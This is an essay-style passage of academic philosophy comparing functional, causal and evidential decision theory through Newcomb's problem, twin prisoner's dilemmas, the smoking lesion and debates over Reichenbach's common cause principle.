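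The calculator comparison is less damaging to CDT than it looks, because a cosmic ray could make a calculator show 3159. Yudkowsky has the causal decision theorist reply similarly that if an outside force the predictor did not foresee pressed the button for one box on his behalf, he would get nothing, as he expected. The timeless decision theorist suggests that he instead try choosing one box himself and see what happens. The outside force changes a token and leaves the decision function alone, whereas choosing one box himself would require a different output from the function. Each test comes out as its proposer predicts, so the dispute is over which one shows what would have happened if the causal theorist had chosen differently.

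In the twin prisoner's dilemma, both choices depend on a single logical node, which represents the output of the twins' shared decision function. If an FDT agent sets this output to "cooperate", both twins cooperate and she receives $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she receives $1,000. She does not consider the payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0, because they would require one function to have two outputs for the same input. A CDT agent does consider them, because she holds her twin's choice fixed while varying her own.

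The 99% predictor does not fit the definition of subjunctive dependence as neatly as the twins do. She needs only a usually accurate representation of the agent's function and need not compute it. Yudkowsky had earlier drawn an arrow from an agent's computation to an imperfect prediction of it, and he admitted that his reasons were somewhat ad hoc. He wrote that causal graphs are not obviously suited to uncertainty about related mathematical claims.

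### The smoking lesion

FDT and EDT recommend the same action in both of these cases. The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms, is supposed to separate them. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but an arterial lesion makes people who have it love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer. An agent who cannot tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

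In the model that Yudkowsky and Soares use for EDT, people smoke if and only if they have the lesion. An EDT agent therefore takes smoking as a sign of the lesion. She values smoking at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 and refraining at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, so she refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking cannot give her the lesion or the cancer.

An FDT agent also smokes. In her graph, an arrow runs from her decision function to smoking, but not to the lesion or the cancer. If r is her probability of avoiding cancer, refraining is worth r × $1,000,000 and smoking is worth r × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The table shows the gain or loss, calculated under each theory, from giving up the extra $1,000 in each problem.

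| Choice | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box instead of two | +$979,000 | −$1,000 | +$979,000 |
| Cooperating with a perfect twin instead of defecting | +$999,000 | −$1,000 | +$999,000 |
| Refraining instead of smoking | +$979,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

The last line simplifies the smoking lesion slightly. In their formal version, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion influences an agent who follows FDT by affecting her preferences. She values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and mildly dislikes it if she doesn't. Her preferences are among the inputs to her decision, so the lesion determines which of two decision functions controls her act, but she cannot tell which. The function that favours smoking controls her act only if she has the lesion. If she has it with probability p, choosing to smoke gains p × $1,000, or $200 if p is 0.2. The gain is smaller but still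 positive, and the risk of cancer remains the same.

The philosopher Ellery Eells had objected that it is odd for an agent not to know what she wants. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and add a second objection. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion for an EDT agent to worry about. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. The problem is therefore weak evidence against EDT, but it still shows which arrows an FDT agent would draw.

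### Why the predictor and the lesion differ

In Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, something earlier affects both the agent's act and her chance of the million, but the act does not affect that chance. A CDT agent can use the same graph for both and change only the labels. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently take one box and smoke. Nozick had already challenged people who would take one box to explain how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like the lesion.

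Yudkowsky argues for a difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking case that even a causal decision theorist can accept. Suppose a CDT agent could bind herself to take only box B before the predictor examines her. The predictor would then probably fill the box, and she could expect $990,000, compared with about $11,000 if she remained free and the predictor expected her to take both boxes. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for this commitment. But she would refuse even a free commitment not to smoke, because it would cost her the $1,000 pleasure of smoking without making her any safer.

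The argument shows that the two problems differ in a way that matters to a CDT agent, since only an early commitment causes the predictor to fill the box. It does not show that she should take one box after the predictor has left. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that it can be rational to want to commit beforehand and then to act otherwise once the chance to commit has passed. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, because they think a correct theory of rational choice should not advise agents to stop following it.

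The same test gives a different result for the twins. If someone privately offers one of two existing twins a commitment to cooperate, accepting it cannot affect the other twin and would cost her $1,000, so a CDT agent would refuse. She would want the commitment only if she could make it before whatever made the twins alike. FDT still treats the twins as linked, so subjunctive dependence can exist where a CDT agent sees no benefit in committing.

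Under FDT, the predictor and the lesion differ in what would change if the agent's decision function had a different output. The predictor works from a representation of that function, such as a mental model, notes on paper or a computer simulation. If the function's output were "take both boxes", an accurate representation would give the same result, and box B would probably be empty. The lesion causes cancer without representing anyone's decision. If the function's output were "refrain", the lesion would still be there and would be just as dangerous.

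*Cheating Death in Damascus* adds a reason why no arrow can run from a lesion to the logical node. A lesion cannot change a function's output for given inputs, just as it cannot change the sum of 6288 and 1048. It can only affect which function controls the agent's body, or sometimes override the result. Yudkowsky drew his graph the same way for a version of the problem in which a gene makes people chew gum and makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, which gum protects against. Among people with the gene, 89% of gum chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%.

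The logical links in the gum example connect people's decisions to one another, not to the gene. Yudkowsky supposes that people without the gene follow EDT and avoid gum, while those with the gene all use another decision procedure, which leads them to chew it. If a carrier imagines her procedure recommending against gum, she has to imagine the other carriers avoiding it too. Then nobody would chew gum, avoiding it would no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more carriers would die. An EDT agent who hopes to learn good news by avoiding gum is imagining that she alone would choose differently from everyone else who reasons as she does.

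A predictor can be accurate without its prediction subjunctively depending on the agent's decision. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a case in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction would be the same whatever her decision function's output. A CDT agent would pay nothing to commit herself to taking one box, because the commitment would not change her eye colour. An FDT agent may therefore choose differently when facing two predictors who are equally accurate about blue-eyed people, if they make their predictions in different ways. It is disputed how much a predictor must know about an agent's reasoning before the prediction depends on it.

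## Do all correlations need a causal explanation?

Reichenbach's principle requires an earlier common cause when two correlated things do not affect each other. A logical node cannot be that cause because it is not an event. How much this counts against the node depends on whether the principle has other exceptions. In an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the principle, Frank Arntzenius wrote that it does not appear to be universally valid and that philosophers disagree about when it holds. In several of the disputed cases, something other than an earlier event seems to explain the correlation, so they are useful comparisons for the two calculators.

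### Sea levels and bread prices

A well-known exception comes from Sober's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001). Over the past few centuries, sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen, from separate causes. Neither affects the other, and a common cause seems implausible. Sober illustrated the case with figures for eight years, which San Pedro analysed in a reassessment with almost the same title.

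| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| British bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.625 |

Both quantities are below their averages in the first four years and above them in the last four. In a year picked at random, each has a 1/2 probability of being above average. If they were independent, both would be above average with probability 1/4, but the actual probability is 1/2. The correlation coefficient between the two rows is 0.99.

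Statisticians have known about such correlations for a century. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, retells an example from Udny Yule, who called such results "nonsense correlations". Between 1866 and 1911, the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England had a correlation of 0.9512 with the death rate.

Two series that both rise steadily are correlated because a correlation coefficient compares each value with the average of its series. The early values are below average in both series, and the late values are above average in both. As the series get longer, the coefficient approaches 1, whatever the relation between their fluctuations around the trend. Johansen also describes random walks, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The coefficient between two independent random walks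 does not converge as the series get longer, and it can still take any value between −1 and 1.

In 2003 the economist Kevin Hoover used this point to defend Reichenbach's principle. As San Pedro reports, Hoover distinguishes an association in a sample from a correlation in the probabilities behind the sample, and holds that only the correlation can reveal something real about a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the distinction with an urn of black and white balls. The proportion of black balls drawn is a good estimate of the proportion in the urn only if one draw does not affect the next. But the sea level in one year is usually close to the previous year's, so eight years of measurements are not like eight independent draws.

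The yearly changes are more informative than the levels. In Sober's figures, the changes have a correlation of only 0.47, and all of it comes from year 5, the only year in which the sea rose by more than 1. A single year is poor evidence that the sea and the price of bread are connected.

Hoover's defence risks excluding too much, because many ordinary examples also involve time series. An actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so the encyclopedia's entry warns that excluding all such data might also exclude Reichenbach's theatre troupe. Daniel Steel, another philosopher whom San Pedro discusses, accepts the correlation as genuine and explains it as the result of combining two periods. In the first four years neither quantity is ever above average, and in the last four both always are. The quantities are uncorrelated within each period and become correlated only when the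 periods are combined.

The period therefore screens off the two quantities from each other. San Pedro makes this explicit by adding the event that a year is later than average. Given that event, both quantities are above average with probability 1. But he admits he cannot see how a year's being late could cause anything. He concludes that the correlation is purely formal, a product of how we model the data, and needs no causal explanation.

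San Pedro also relies on a theorem by Hofer-Szabó, Rédei and Szabó that bears on the logical node. Given any finite set of correlations in a classical probability model, one can enlarge the model so that each correlation has an event that meets all of Reichenbach's conditions on probabilities. Screening off is one of these conditions, so the fact that a logical node screens off two displays cannot by itself show that it explains their agreement.

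But the node has independent support, because the observer found it by inspecting the machines rather than constructing it to fit the displays. The sea and the bakeries share no comparable feature. Papineau points out that each year's bread price depends on the previous year's price, and each year's sea level on the previous year's level. The correlation appears only because we pair values from the same year. If the laws that raise the sea had been different, bread would have cost the same.

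### Separate systems with similar laws

Sober's paper also draws on biology, where similarities between species have two main sources. In homology, two species inherit a trait from a common ancestor. In homoplasy, each evolves the trait separately, so separate processes can produce similar results that have no common origin. Arntzenius makes a similar point about the bread and sea levels, that separate systems governed by similar laws can evolve alike.

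Similar laws can produce a much closer agreement than that between two rising trends. Suppose physicists have large samples of a new radioactive isotope in Outer Mongolia and on Neptune. They know that its half-life, the time in which half the atoms decay, is either one day or two days, and they consider these equally likely. After two days, each sample will have a quarter of its atoms left if the half-life is one day and half of them left if it is two. The physicists give each result a probability of 0.5, but they are almost certain that the two samples will match. Once they know the half-life, they learn nothing new about one sample by looking at the other.

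The half-life plays almost the same role as the logical node. It screens off the two samples from each other, it is not an earlier event, and a physicist can specify it before anyone examines the samples. It also supports a counterfactual, since both samples would have decayed at a different rate if the half-life had been different. The logical-link proposal therefore has an uncontroversial precedent in which two systems agree because of something general, not because an earlier event influenced both.

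However, a half-life is not a mathematical truth like the calculators' product. Nothing in mathematics rules out an isotope with a half-life of three days, so the physicists have to measure the half-life.

A second example removes this last difference. A double pendulum is a rod hanging from the end of another rod, and it swings so irregularly that its motion is very hard to predict. Suppose two identical ones start in exactly the same position under the same gravity, and nothing disturbs them. An observer who knows their starting position and the laws of motion, but hasn't solved the equations, can't tell where either will point after a minute. She can still expect them to point the same way. The laws of motion map a starting state to a later state, as a function maps an input to an output, so her situation is the same as that of the observer of the calculators.

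This is the closest that similar laws come to a shared computation, and it requires an exact match. If one pendulum starts slightly higher than the other, they will soon swing differently, and we can learn little about where one points by solving the equations for the other. Bread prices and sea levels are even further from sharing a computation, because the laws that govern them are alike only in producing a rise. It is also an open question whether a pendulum computes anything, in the sense that Yudkowsky and Soares need, just by obeying a law.

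### When events overlap

Some correlations exist because the two events are not fully separate. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Region A covers 10% of the board and lies inside region B, which covers 40%. The dart lands in both regions with probability 0.10, whereas the probability would be 0.04 if the two events were independent. If nothing determines where the dart lands, no earlier event will screen off the correlation. The correlation still isn't puzzling, because any dart that lands in A must also land in B.

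The encyclopedia's entry connects this case with a restriction in David Lewis's theory of causation. If someone had not typed the letters L-e-w, she would not have typed the word "Lewis". But typing the letters did not cause her to type the word, because the first act is part of the second. Lewis therefore considered only distinct events, and excluded pairs in which one logically entails the other. Reichenbach's principle seems to need a similar restriction, though the entry calls finding the right one an unsolved problem.

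It is unclear whether Reichenbach's principle covers the calculators. Their displays are in different places, and neither reading entails the other, because either machine could break. But for an observer who has established that both machines will multiply 678 by 987 correctly, "Mongolia shows 669186" and "Neptune shows 669186" are logically equivalent. A defender of the principle could therefore treat the calculators like the dart, as a case outside its scope. This would save the principle, but the defender would have to concede that the remaining correlation has a logical source rather than a physical one.

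### Bell correlations

A conservation law can also link two events. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry, a 2 kg brick falls on a hard edge and breaks in two. If one piece weighs 1.2 kg, the other must weigh 0.8 kg. Suppose the break is pure chance and produces these two weights with probability *r*, less than 1. The two weights then occur together with probability *r*, but if they were independent, that probability would be *r*². No earlier event can screen them off from each other, because such an event would have to determine where the brick breaks.

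In classical physics, chance and conservation laws do not combine in this way, but on some interpretations of quantum mechanics they do. Quantum mechanics also provides a more serious exception. Physicists can prepare two photons in an entangled state, a joint state that they cannot describe by giving each photon its own state. They send the photons to separate laboratories. In each laboratory, an experimenter picks one of two angles for a filter and records +1 if the photon passes through and −1 if it doesn't. The laboratories are so far apart that no signal travelling at or below the speed of light could carry one experimenter's choice to the other laboratory in time to affect the result there.

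Call the results in the first laboratory A₁ and A₂, depending on the angle, and those in the second B₁ and B₂. For each pair of angles, the experimenters multiply their two results and take the average over many photons. They then combine the four averages into one quantity, known as CHSH after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt:

S = average(A₁B₁) + average(A₁B₂) + average(A₂B₁) − average(A₂B₂)

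Suppose that the photons agreed at their source on a result for every angle. Each pair would then have fixed values for A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂, and its contribution to S would be

A₁(B₁ + B₂) + A₂(B₁ − B₂).

Because B₁ and B₂ are each +1 or −1, one of the brackets is zero and the other is +2 or −2. Every pair therefore contributes +2 or −2, so the average lies between −2 and +2. The limit is the same if the source fixes only the probabilities of the results, as long as it screens off the two laboratories from each other and does not influence which angles the experimenters pick.

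Quantum mechanics predicts that S can reach 2√2, or about 2.83. At the best angles, the first three averages are each 0.707 and the fourth is −0.707, so the results match about 85% of the time for three pairs of angles and differ about 85% of the time for the fourth. Photons that carried instructions from their source could produce these matches and mismatches at most 75% of the time on average. Papineau notes that John Bell proved the first result of this kind in 1964 and that Alain Aspect's experiments in the early 1980s supported quantum mechanics. *Common Cause Principle*, an encyclopedia article, says that the proof rules out a single common cause for the correlations at all the different angles. The article leaves open whether each correlation might have its own common cause.

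Like a common cause, a shared computation cannot explain these correlations if each photon has only local inputs. Suppose that both photons carry out the same computation, and that its inputs are the angle of the photon's own filter and whatever the photon brought from the source. The computation has one output for each angle, so it again fixes A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂, and S cannot exceed 2. For S to exceed 2, the computation in one laboratory would need the angle in the other as an input, which would bring back the influence over a distance that the shared computation was supposed to replace.

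The leading responses therefore give up something else. Bohmian mechanics allows a measurement on one photon to affect the other instantly. The many-worlds interpretation denies that each measurement has just one result. Superdeterminism denies that the experimenters' choices of angle are independent of the photons' state at the source. Jenann Ismael and Jonathan Schaffer propose in *Quantum Holism* that entangled systems have a "common ground", so that the two photons are aspects of something more unified. Like the logical link, this common ground is something shared that explains an agreement without being an earlier cause, but it is physical. Bell correlations weaken the general demand for common causes, but they are not evidence for logical links.

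### Can arithmetic explain a physical fact?

A debate about whether mathematics can explain physical events offers closer support for the logical-link proposal. The philosopher Marc Lange discusses a mother who tries to divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by 3. Lange holds that this explanation is not causal, and that it makes her failure inevitable in a stronger sense than any law of nature could, since she would still have failed if the forces between physical objects had been different.

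Suppose that a second mother tries the same thing on Neptune. Both fail, neither affects the other, and nobody who knows arithmetic would call it a coincidence. There may be a common cause of their both having 23 strawberries and three children, perhaps because the same firm delivered the fruit. But 23 is not divisible by three whatever the firm does, and this explains why every such attempt must fail. If Lange is right that this fact explains the first mother's failure, it seems also to explain why both mothers get the same result.

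Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley give an account that is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. They explain the role of mathematics through conditionals about how the physical world would have differed if the mathematics had been different. A standard example is the North American cicadas that emerge from the ground every 13 or 17 years. Some biologists suggest that prime-numbered cycles help them avoid predators that also appear in cycles. If the cycles started together, cicadas with a 12-year cycle would meet predators with cycles of 2, 3, 4 or 6 years every time they emerged, while cicadas with a 13-year cycle would meet a two-year predator only once every 26 years. On this account, the fact that 13 is prime explains the 13-year cycle partly because the cicadas would not have evolved that cycle if 13 had not been prime. Like the conditionals about calculators, this one supposes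 something impossible.

Critics reply that the physical facts do the explaining and the numbers merely describe them. Three groups of seven strawberries leave two over, and one can see this by moving the fruit around, without mentioning the number 23. A defender can answer that this explains only one mother's failure, and that the other's needs a separate explanation. The critics' reply is therefore weaker when the fact to be explained is an agreement between separate cases.

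Another objection is that mathematical necessity is the same in both directions, so something else must determine which fact explains which. If a mother divides her strawberries equally among three children, it follows that she did not start with 23, but her success does not explain how many she had. A logical node has the same problem, because the observer can infer the product from a display as easily as the display from the product. Yudkowsky assumes in his graph that the arrow runs from the product to the display. Lange's example makes that direction plausible but does not provide a general rule for it.

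The strawberry case also differs from the calculator case because the mother fails whatever she does, whereas a calculator shows 669186 only because somebody built it to multiply correctly. Explaining the display therefore requires both the arithmetic and the engineering. The same would be true of the twins, whose choices could follow from a shared decision function only if their brains reliably carry it out.

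### The digits of π and the method of shortest programs

*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008) offers a way to measure how much of an agreement to credit to mathematics and how much to a shared history. Ordinary causal inference needs many repetitions, but people often infer a cause from two single objects, for example when two texts are so alike that one author must have copied from the other. To handle such cases, Janzing and Schölkopf replace probabilities with the lengths of computer programs.

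Write each object as a string of ones and zeros. Its complexity, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y),

apart from a constant that depends on the programming language. If this number is large, Janzing and Schölkopf infer that the objects have a common past, meaning that one influenced the other or that something else influenced both.

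They imagine two people who are each asked to write down a thousand binary digits and who write the same string, beginning 1100100100001111110. It looks as if they must have communicated. Then someone notices that the string is π in binary, and it is easy to believe that both thought of it separately. The table compares this case with two others, assuming for illustration that a 100-bit program can print these digits.

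| Two strings of 1,000 digits | Complexity of each | Complexity of both together | Mutual information | Inferred common past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sequences of coin flips | About 1,000 | About 2,000 | About 0 | No |
| Two copies of one sequence of coin flips | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | About 1,000 | Yes |
| The digits of π, written twice | About 100 | About 100 | About 100 | Not on the strength of the match alone |

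When two people write the same thousand digits of π, only their choice of π could be a coincidence. Once both have decided to write π and know how to calculate it, their digits have to match. This is a much smaller coincidence than matching a thousand digits by chance. Yudkowsky's two coins match for a thousand flips without any such rule, so only a physical connection would make their agreement believable.

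What counts as a coincidence also depends on what one already knows. Janzing and Schölkopf point out that the genes of two unrelated people share a lot of information because both people are human. Someone who already has a good general description of the human genome can set those similarities aside and look for others, which might show that the two people are more closely related.

The algorithmic Markov condition applies the same idea to causal graphs. Given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, its non-effects should provide no further information about it. The calculators satisfy this condition without a logical node. Their states contain the numbers 678 and 987 and the instructions for multiplying them, so a short program can compute either display from them. Given these states, knowing the display in Mongolia barely shortens the description of the one on Neptune.

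This need not contradict Yudkowsky's argument that the graph needs a logical node, because the two approaches measure different things. Complexity depends only on a program's length, not its running time. The method therefore treats the result of a calculation as known once its inputs are known, like the logically omniscient person who had no use for the node. If only programs that finish within an hour counted, and the calculators were working on a problem that takes a week, no allowed program could get the result from the machines' states. A description of either display would then have to spell out its digits, but someone who had one display could copy it to describe the other. The displays would again share information that their causes did not supply, so the graph would again need a further variable. Janzing and Schölkopf consider limits on computing resources because no program can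 calculate K(x) for every string, not to model a reasoner who is short of time.

Their method also requires a causal explanation where the logical-link proposal gives none. If the same complex rule produces two objects from their causes, Janzing and Schölkopf infer a further causal link that explains why the rule is the same. For example, two machines that print the same long and irregular string might have the same designer. They adopt this as a first principle because deriving it from the rest of their theory would be circular. On this view, a common history must explain why the twins reason alike, just as a common factory must explain why the calculators work alike. A causal decision theorist can accept that mathematics explains the rest and still maintain that the common history is the only real connection between the twins.

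## Can a common cause replace the logical link?

If a common history is the only real connection between the twins, then whatever made them alike should explain their agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that subjunctive dependence may at first look like the effect of a common cause, since any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same historical events. But they respond that someone who found two working calculators performing the same calculation on different sides of the universe might suspect that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. They also imagine two species that separately develop and adopt the same theory of rational choice. They say that laws of nature or mathematical structures might explain such a convergence, but that the explanation need not be causal.

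### What the distant calculators show

If both calculators add 6288 and 1048 and never make mistakes, both show 7336 every time. Their agreement still needs explaining, but their outputs are not statistically correlated because they never vary. Reichenbach's principle requires a common cause only for correlations, so the example does not refute it.

Two reliable machines that add 6288 and 1048 must agree because those numbers have only one sum. A defender of common causes might point out that the two places share a distant past and the same laws of physics, but these could explain why each place has the materials to build a reliable machine.

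An engineer can test each calculator separately, without seeing the other's display, and the calculators that pass will still agree. Their agreement therefore doesn't come from selecting matching pairs, even though the example considers only calculators that work. An experimenter who reports only matching pairs of prisoners, by contrast, has to compare their choices first.

The example of the two species is weaker. Philosophers dispute which theory of choice is correct, so there is no agreed test that both species must have passed. The species might also reason alike because similar environments rewarded similar behaviour, as in convergent evolution. In that case, similar but separate causes would explain why both use the same decision function, and the function would explain only why they then make the same choice when they face the same problem.

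### A population of twins

A frequency correlation requires something that varies from case to case. For example, each pair in a large population of twins might play the prisoner's dilemma once. A twin's design is the physical make-up that produces her choice. In 60% of the pairs, both twins have a design that makes them cooperate, and in the other 40%, both have one that makes them defect.

Each twin cooperates with probability 0.6. If their choices were independent, both would cooperate in 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6), but both cooperate in 60%. Whatever gave each pair its design is a textbook common cause. It came before both choices, makes each twin more likely to cooperate, and screens off the choices from each other. Among pairs with the cooperative design, each twin cooperates with probability 1, and the probability that both cooperate is also 1 (1 × 1), as independence requires.

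This explanation still works if the twins sometimes make mistakes. Suppose that each has an independent 1% chance of doing the opposite of what her design normally produces. Both then cooperate in 58.8% of all pairs, compared with 35.8% if their choices were independent. Among pairs with the cooperative design, both cooperate in 98.01%, which is the rate expected if their choices are independent given the design (0.99 × 0.99). The design therefore accounts for the whole frequency correlation without a logical node.

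A shared function does not produce such a correlation by itself. Suppose that every twin now has the same design, which reads a card numbered from 1 to 10 and cooperates if the number is 6 or lower. If each twin draws her own card, their choices are independent. The same is true of any fixed function *f*. If the inputs X and Y are independent, then for any outputs *a* and *b*,

p(f(X) = a and f(Y) = b) = p(f(X) = a) × p(f(Y) = b).

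The table compares several arrangements, without mistakes.

| Designs | Cards | Both cooperate | Choices match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both twins cooperative in 60% of pairs, both uncooperative in 40% | None | 60% | 100% |
| Every twin cooperates on 6 or lower | One card for each pair | 60% | 100% |
| Every twin cooperates on 6 or lower | A separate card for each twin | 36% | 52% |
| One twin cooperates on 6 or lower, the other on 7 or higher | One card for each pair | 0% | 0% |
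| Every twin always cooperates | None | 100% | 100% |

Wherever the choices are correlated, something that varies between pairs has influenced both twins, either a shared design or a shared card. The rules determine the kind of correlation. When the twins share a card, identical rules make them always match and opposite rules make them always differ. In the last row, as with the distant calculators, the twins always agree but their choices are uncorrelated.

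The distant calculators can produce a correlation if they work through many problems. Suppose that humans and aliens each print a table of all the products from 1 × 1 to 100 × 100. A product is even unless both its factors are odd, so 75% of the entries in each table are even. Someone who repeatedly picks a product at random and looks it up in both tables will find two even entries 75% of the time, rather than the 56.25% expected if the entries were independent. But what she reads varies only because she looks up different products, so her choice of product is a common cause of what she reads in the two tables.

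Credal correlations are different, because a person can be uncertain about something that doesn't vary. Suppose an observer knows that all the twins follow the same rule and draw separate cards. She thinks the rule is equally likely to be "cooperate on 3 or lower" or "cooperate on 9 or lower". Her probability that a given twin cooperates is 0.6 before she sees any choices, and rises to 0.75 if she sees another twin cooperate. Learning the rule would usually remove this correlation, just as learning a coin's bias would remove the correlation between its tosses. The correlation might remain if the rule were too complicated for her to work out what it implies, as it did for the observer of the fully inspected calculators.

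### Supposing that one were a different agent

An FDT agent considers what would happen if her decision function had a different output, which is impossible for a fixed mathematical function. A conditional with an impossible "if" part is called a counterpossible. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why the theory needs one. He suggests that an agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This could be true, since there are possible agents who choose A, whether or not they follow FDT. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed the agent's certainty that she follows FDT without explaining why. He intends his proposal as a clearer version of their theory, but he prefers CDT and thinks that one should not cooperate with a twin.

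Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, makes a similar proposal by distinguishing two readings of "the agent's decision algorithm". It can mean one particular algorithm, whose output could not have been different, or whatever algorithm the agent happens to have. On the second reading, "if the agent's algorithm had recommended one box" describes a possible situation in which she has a different algorithm. Similarly, the solar system has eight planets, and the number eight could not have been odd, but the number of planets could have been odd, since there might have been seven.

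Kocurek argues that this reading gives the recommendations that defenders of FDT want. If the agent's algorithm, whatever it is, had recommended taking one box, a predictor with a reliable indicator of the algorithm's behavior would probably have filled box B. In another case, Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. If the man's algorithm had recommended fleeing to Aleppo, the book would have listed Aleppo, so he may as well stay and have a peaceful evening. Under the same reading, an agent in the smoking lesion problem smokes, because her algorithm did not cause the lesion.

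Kocurek calls the output of the agent's algorithm "in effect" a common cause of her decision and the prediction, though the output is not literally a cause in Reichenbach's sense. But which algorithm the agent has is a contingent fact, and the physical state that gives her that algorithm can exist before the prediction and influence it. On this reading, that state can be an ordinary common cause of the prediction and the decision.

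Kocurek adds that most people do not know which algorithm they have, so their expected value calculations should reflect this uncertainty. The fixed reading matters only to an agent who is certain that her algorithm would be the same whatever it recommended. A person might learn her algorithm through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, or be so convinced by a decision theory that she is certain she would follow it regardless. Artificial agents with access to their own source code might also have this certainty, and Kocurek notes that FDT was originally meant for them. This may be the explanation Schwarz was looking for, but it applies to few people.

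The contingent readings sometimes give different advice from FDT. Schwarz describes a man who is sure that having a child would make his life miserable, but who would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. According to Schwarz, FDT tells the son to have a child, because if FDT had recommended against it, his father might not have had him. If the son supposes only that he himself is the kind of man who remains childless, nothing follows about what his father did, so he should remain childless. Schwarz presents the case as an objection to FDT, and it also shows how much FDT's advice depends on supposing a change in everyone who uses the function.

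The same difference matters to the twins. If one twin supposes that she is the kind of agent who cooperates, what her sister would do depends on what she holds fixed. If she holds fixed that they are alike, her sister would cooperate too. If she holds fixed her sister's actual design, she must imagine that they are no longer alike. Their likeness and her sister's design are both contingent facts, so she can't decide which to hold fixed just by reading the supposition as contingent.

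### Agents that set their own innards

Anna Salamon's *Decision theory* uses Pearl's causal graphs to compare agents that intervene on different things. An agent that sets its physical action behaves like a causal decision theorist, while one that sets the output of its algorithm follows TDT. Salamon also describes an agent that sets its "innards", the physical circuitry between what it senses and what it does.

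An innards agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor scans its brain, because it reasons that one-boxing innards would have caused the predictor to fill box B. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, it cooperates only if having cooperative innards would physically cause the other player to cooperate. An agent that sets its algorithm's output will also cooperate with a player who cannot scan it, if it thinks that player is probably running the same algorithm.

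The difference arises because intervening on the innards cuts them off from their own causes. As a reply in the comments under Salamon's post explains, an innards agent must therefore treat its innards as uncorrelated with everything except their physical effects.

Suppose one twin in the population doesn't know her own design and considers setting it. Setting it cuts the causal arrow to her design from whatever gave the pair their designs, so her sister still cooperates with probability 0.6, whichever design she picks. Cooperating is then worth 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000, and defecting is worth 0.6 × $1,001,000 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $601,000. The common cause explains why the sisters' choices are correlated, but it gives neither of them a reason to cooperate.

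If a twin could instead treat her choice as setting whatever gave the pair its designs, cooperating would be worth $1,000,000 and defecting only $1,000. But the same reasoning would give the wrong answer in the smoking lesion problem, where an earlier cause, the lesion, also influences both the agent's behaviour and something she cares about. The agent could treat her choice as setting the lesion, and she would refrain from smoking for the same bad reason as an EDT agent. A common-cause account therefore has to explain why a supposed choice may change the origin of the twins' designs but not the lesion.

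Exact copies are an easier case for an innards agent. Suppose experimenters copy Andy at 7 am, and the original and the copy play the prisoner's dilemma at 8 am. The original's innards at 7 am caused the copy's, but not the other way round. If Andy knows he is the original, he can cooperate because cooperative innards would also have produced a cooperative copy. If he knows he is the copy, he should defect. If he can't tell and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, cooperating is worth $499,000 more than defecting, whatever he expects the original to do if he is the copy. So an innards agent can cooperate in some cases that might seem to require a logical link, but not when the players are twins from the same factory, because neither twin's innards caused the other's.

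### Spohn's reflexive decision theory

One way around this difficulty is to make the agent's own decision the common cause. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, distinguishes an act from the decision situation that leads to it, which is the set of beliefs and desires that result in an intention. Ordinary graphs for decision problems contain the act but leave out the decision situation. Spohn's "reflexive" graphs add a variable for the decision situation, so an agent can consider what else that situation influences besides her act.

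Eells had already introduced graphs of this kind in 1982. He inferred from Reichenbach's principle that the prediction and the agent's behaviour must have a hidden common cause. In his graph, this cause influences the agent's act only through her decision situation. Knowing her decision situation therefore screens off her act from the hidden cause, and so from the prediction, which means she should take both boxes.

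The population of twins illustrates Eells's argument. With a 1% chance of error, a twin who knows that she has the cooperative design believes her sister has a 99% chance of cooperating, whether or not she cooperates herself. Her expected payoff is $990,000 if she cooperates and $991,000 if she defects, so even an evidential decision theorist defects. But the argument requires the twin to know which choice her design leads to. If she knows her beliefs and desires but hasn't worked out which choice they support, her own conclusion may still be evidence of what her sister will conclude.

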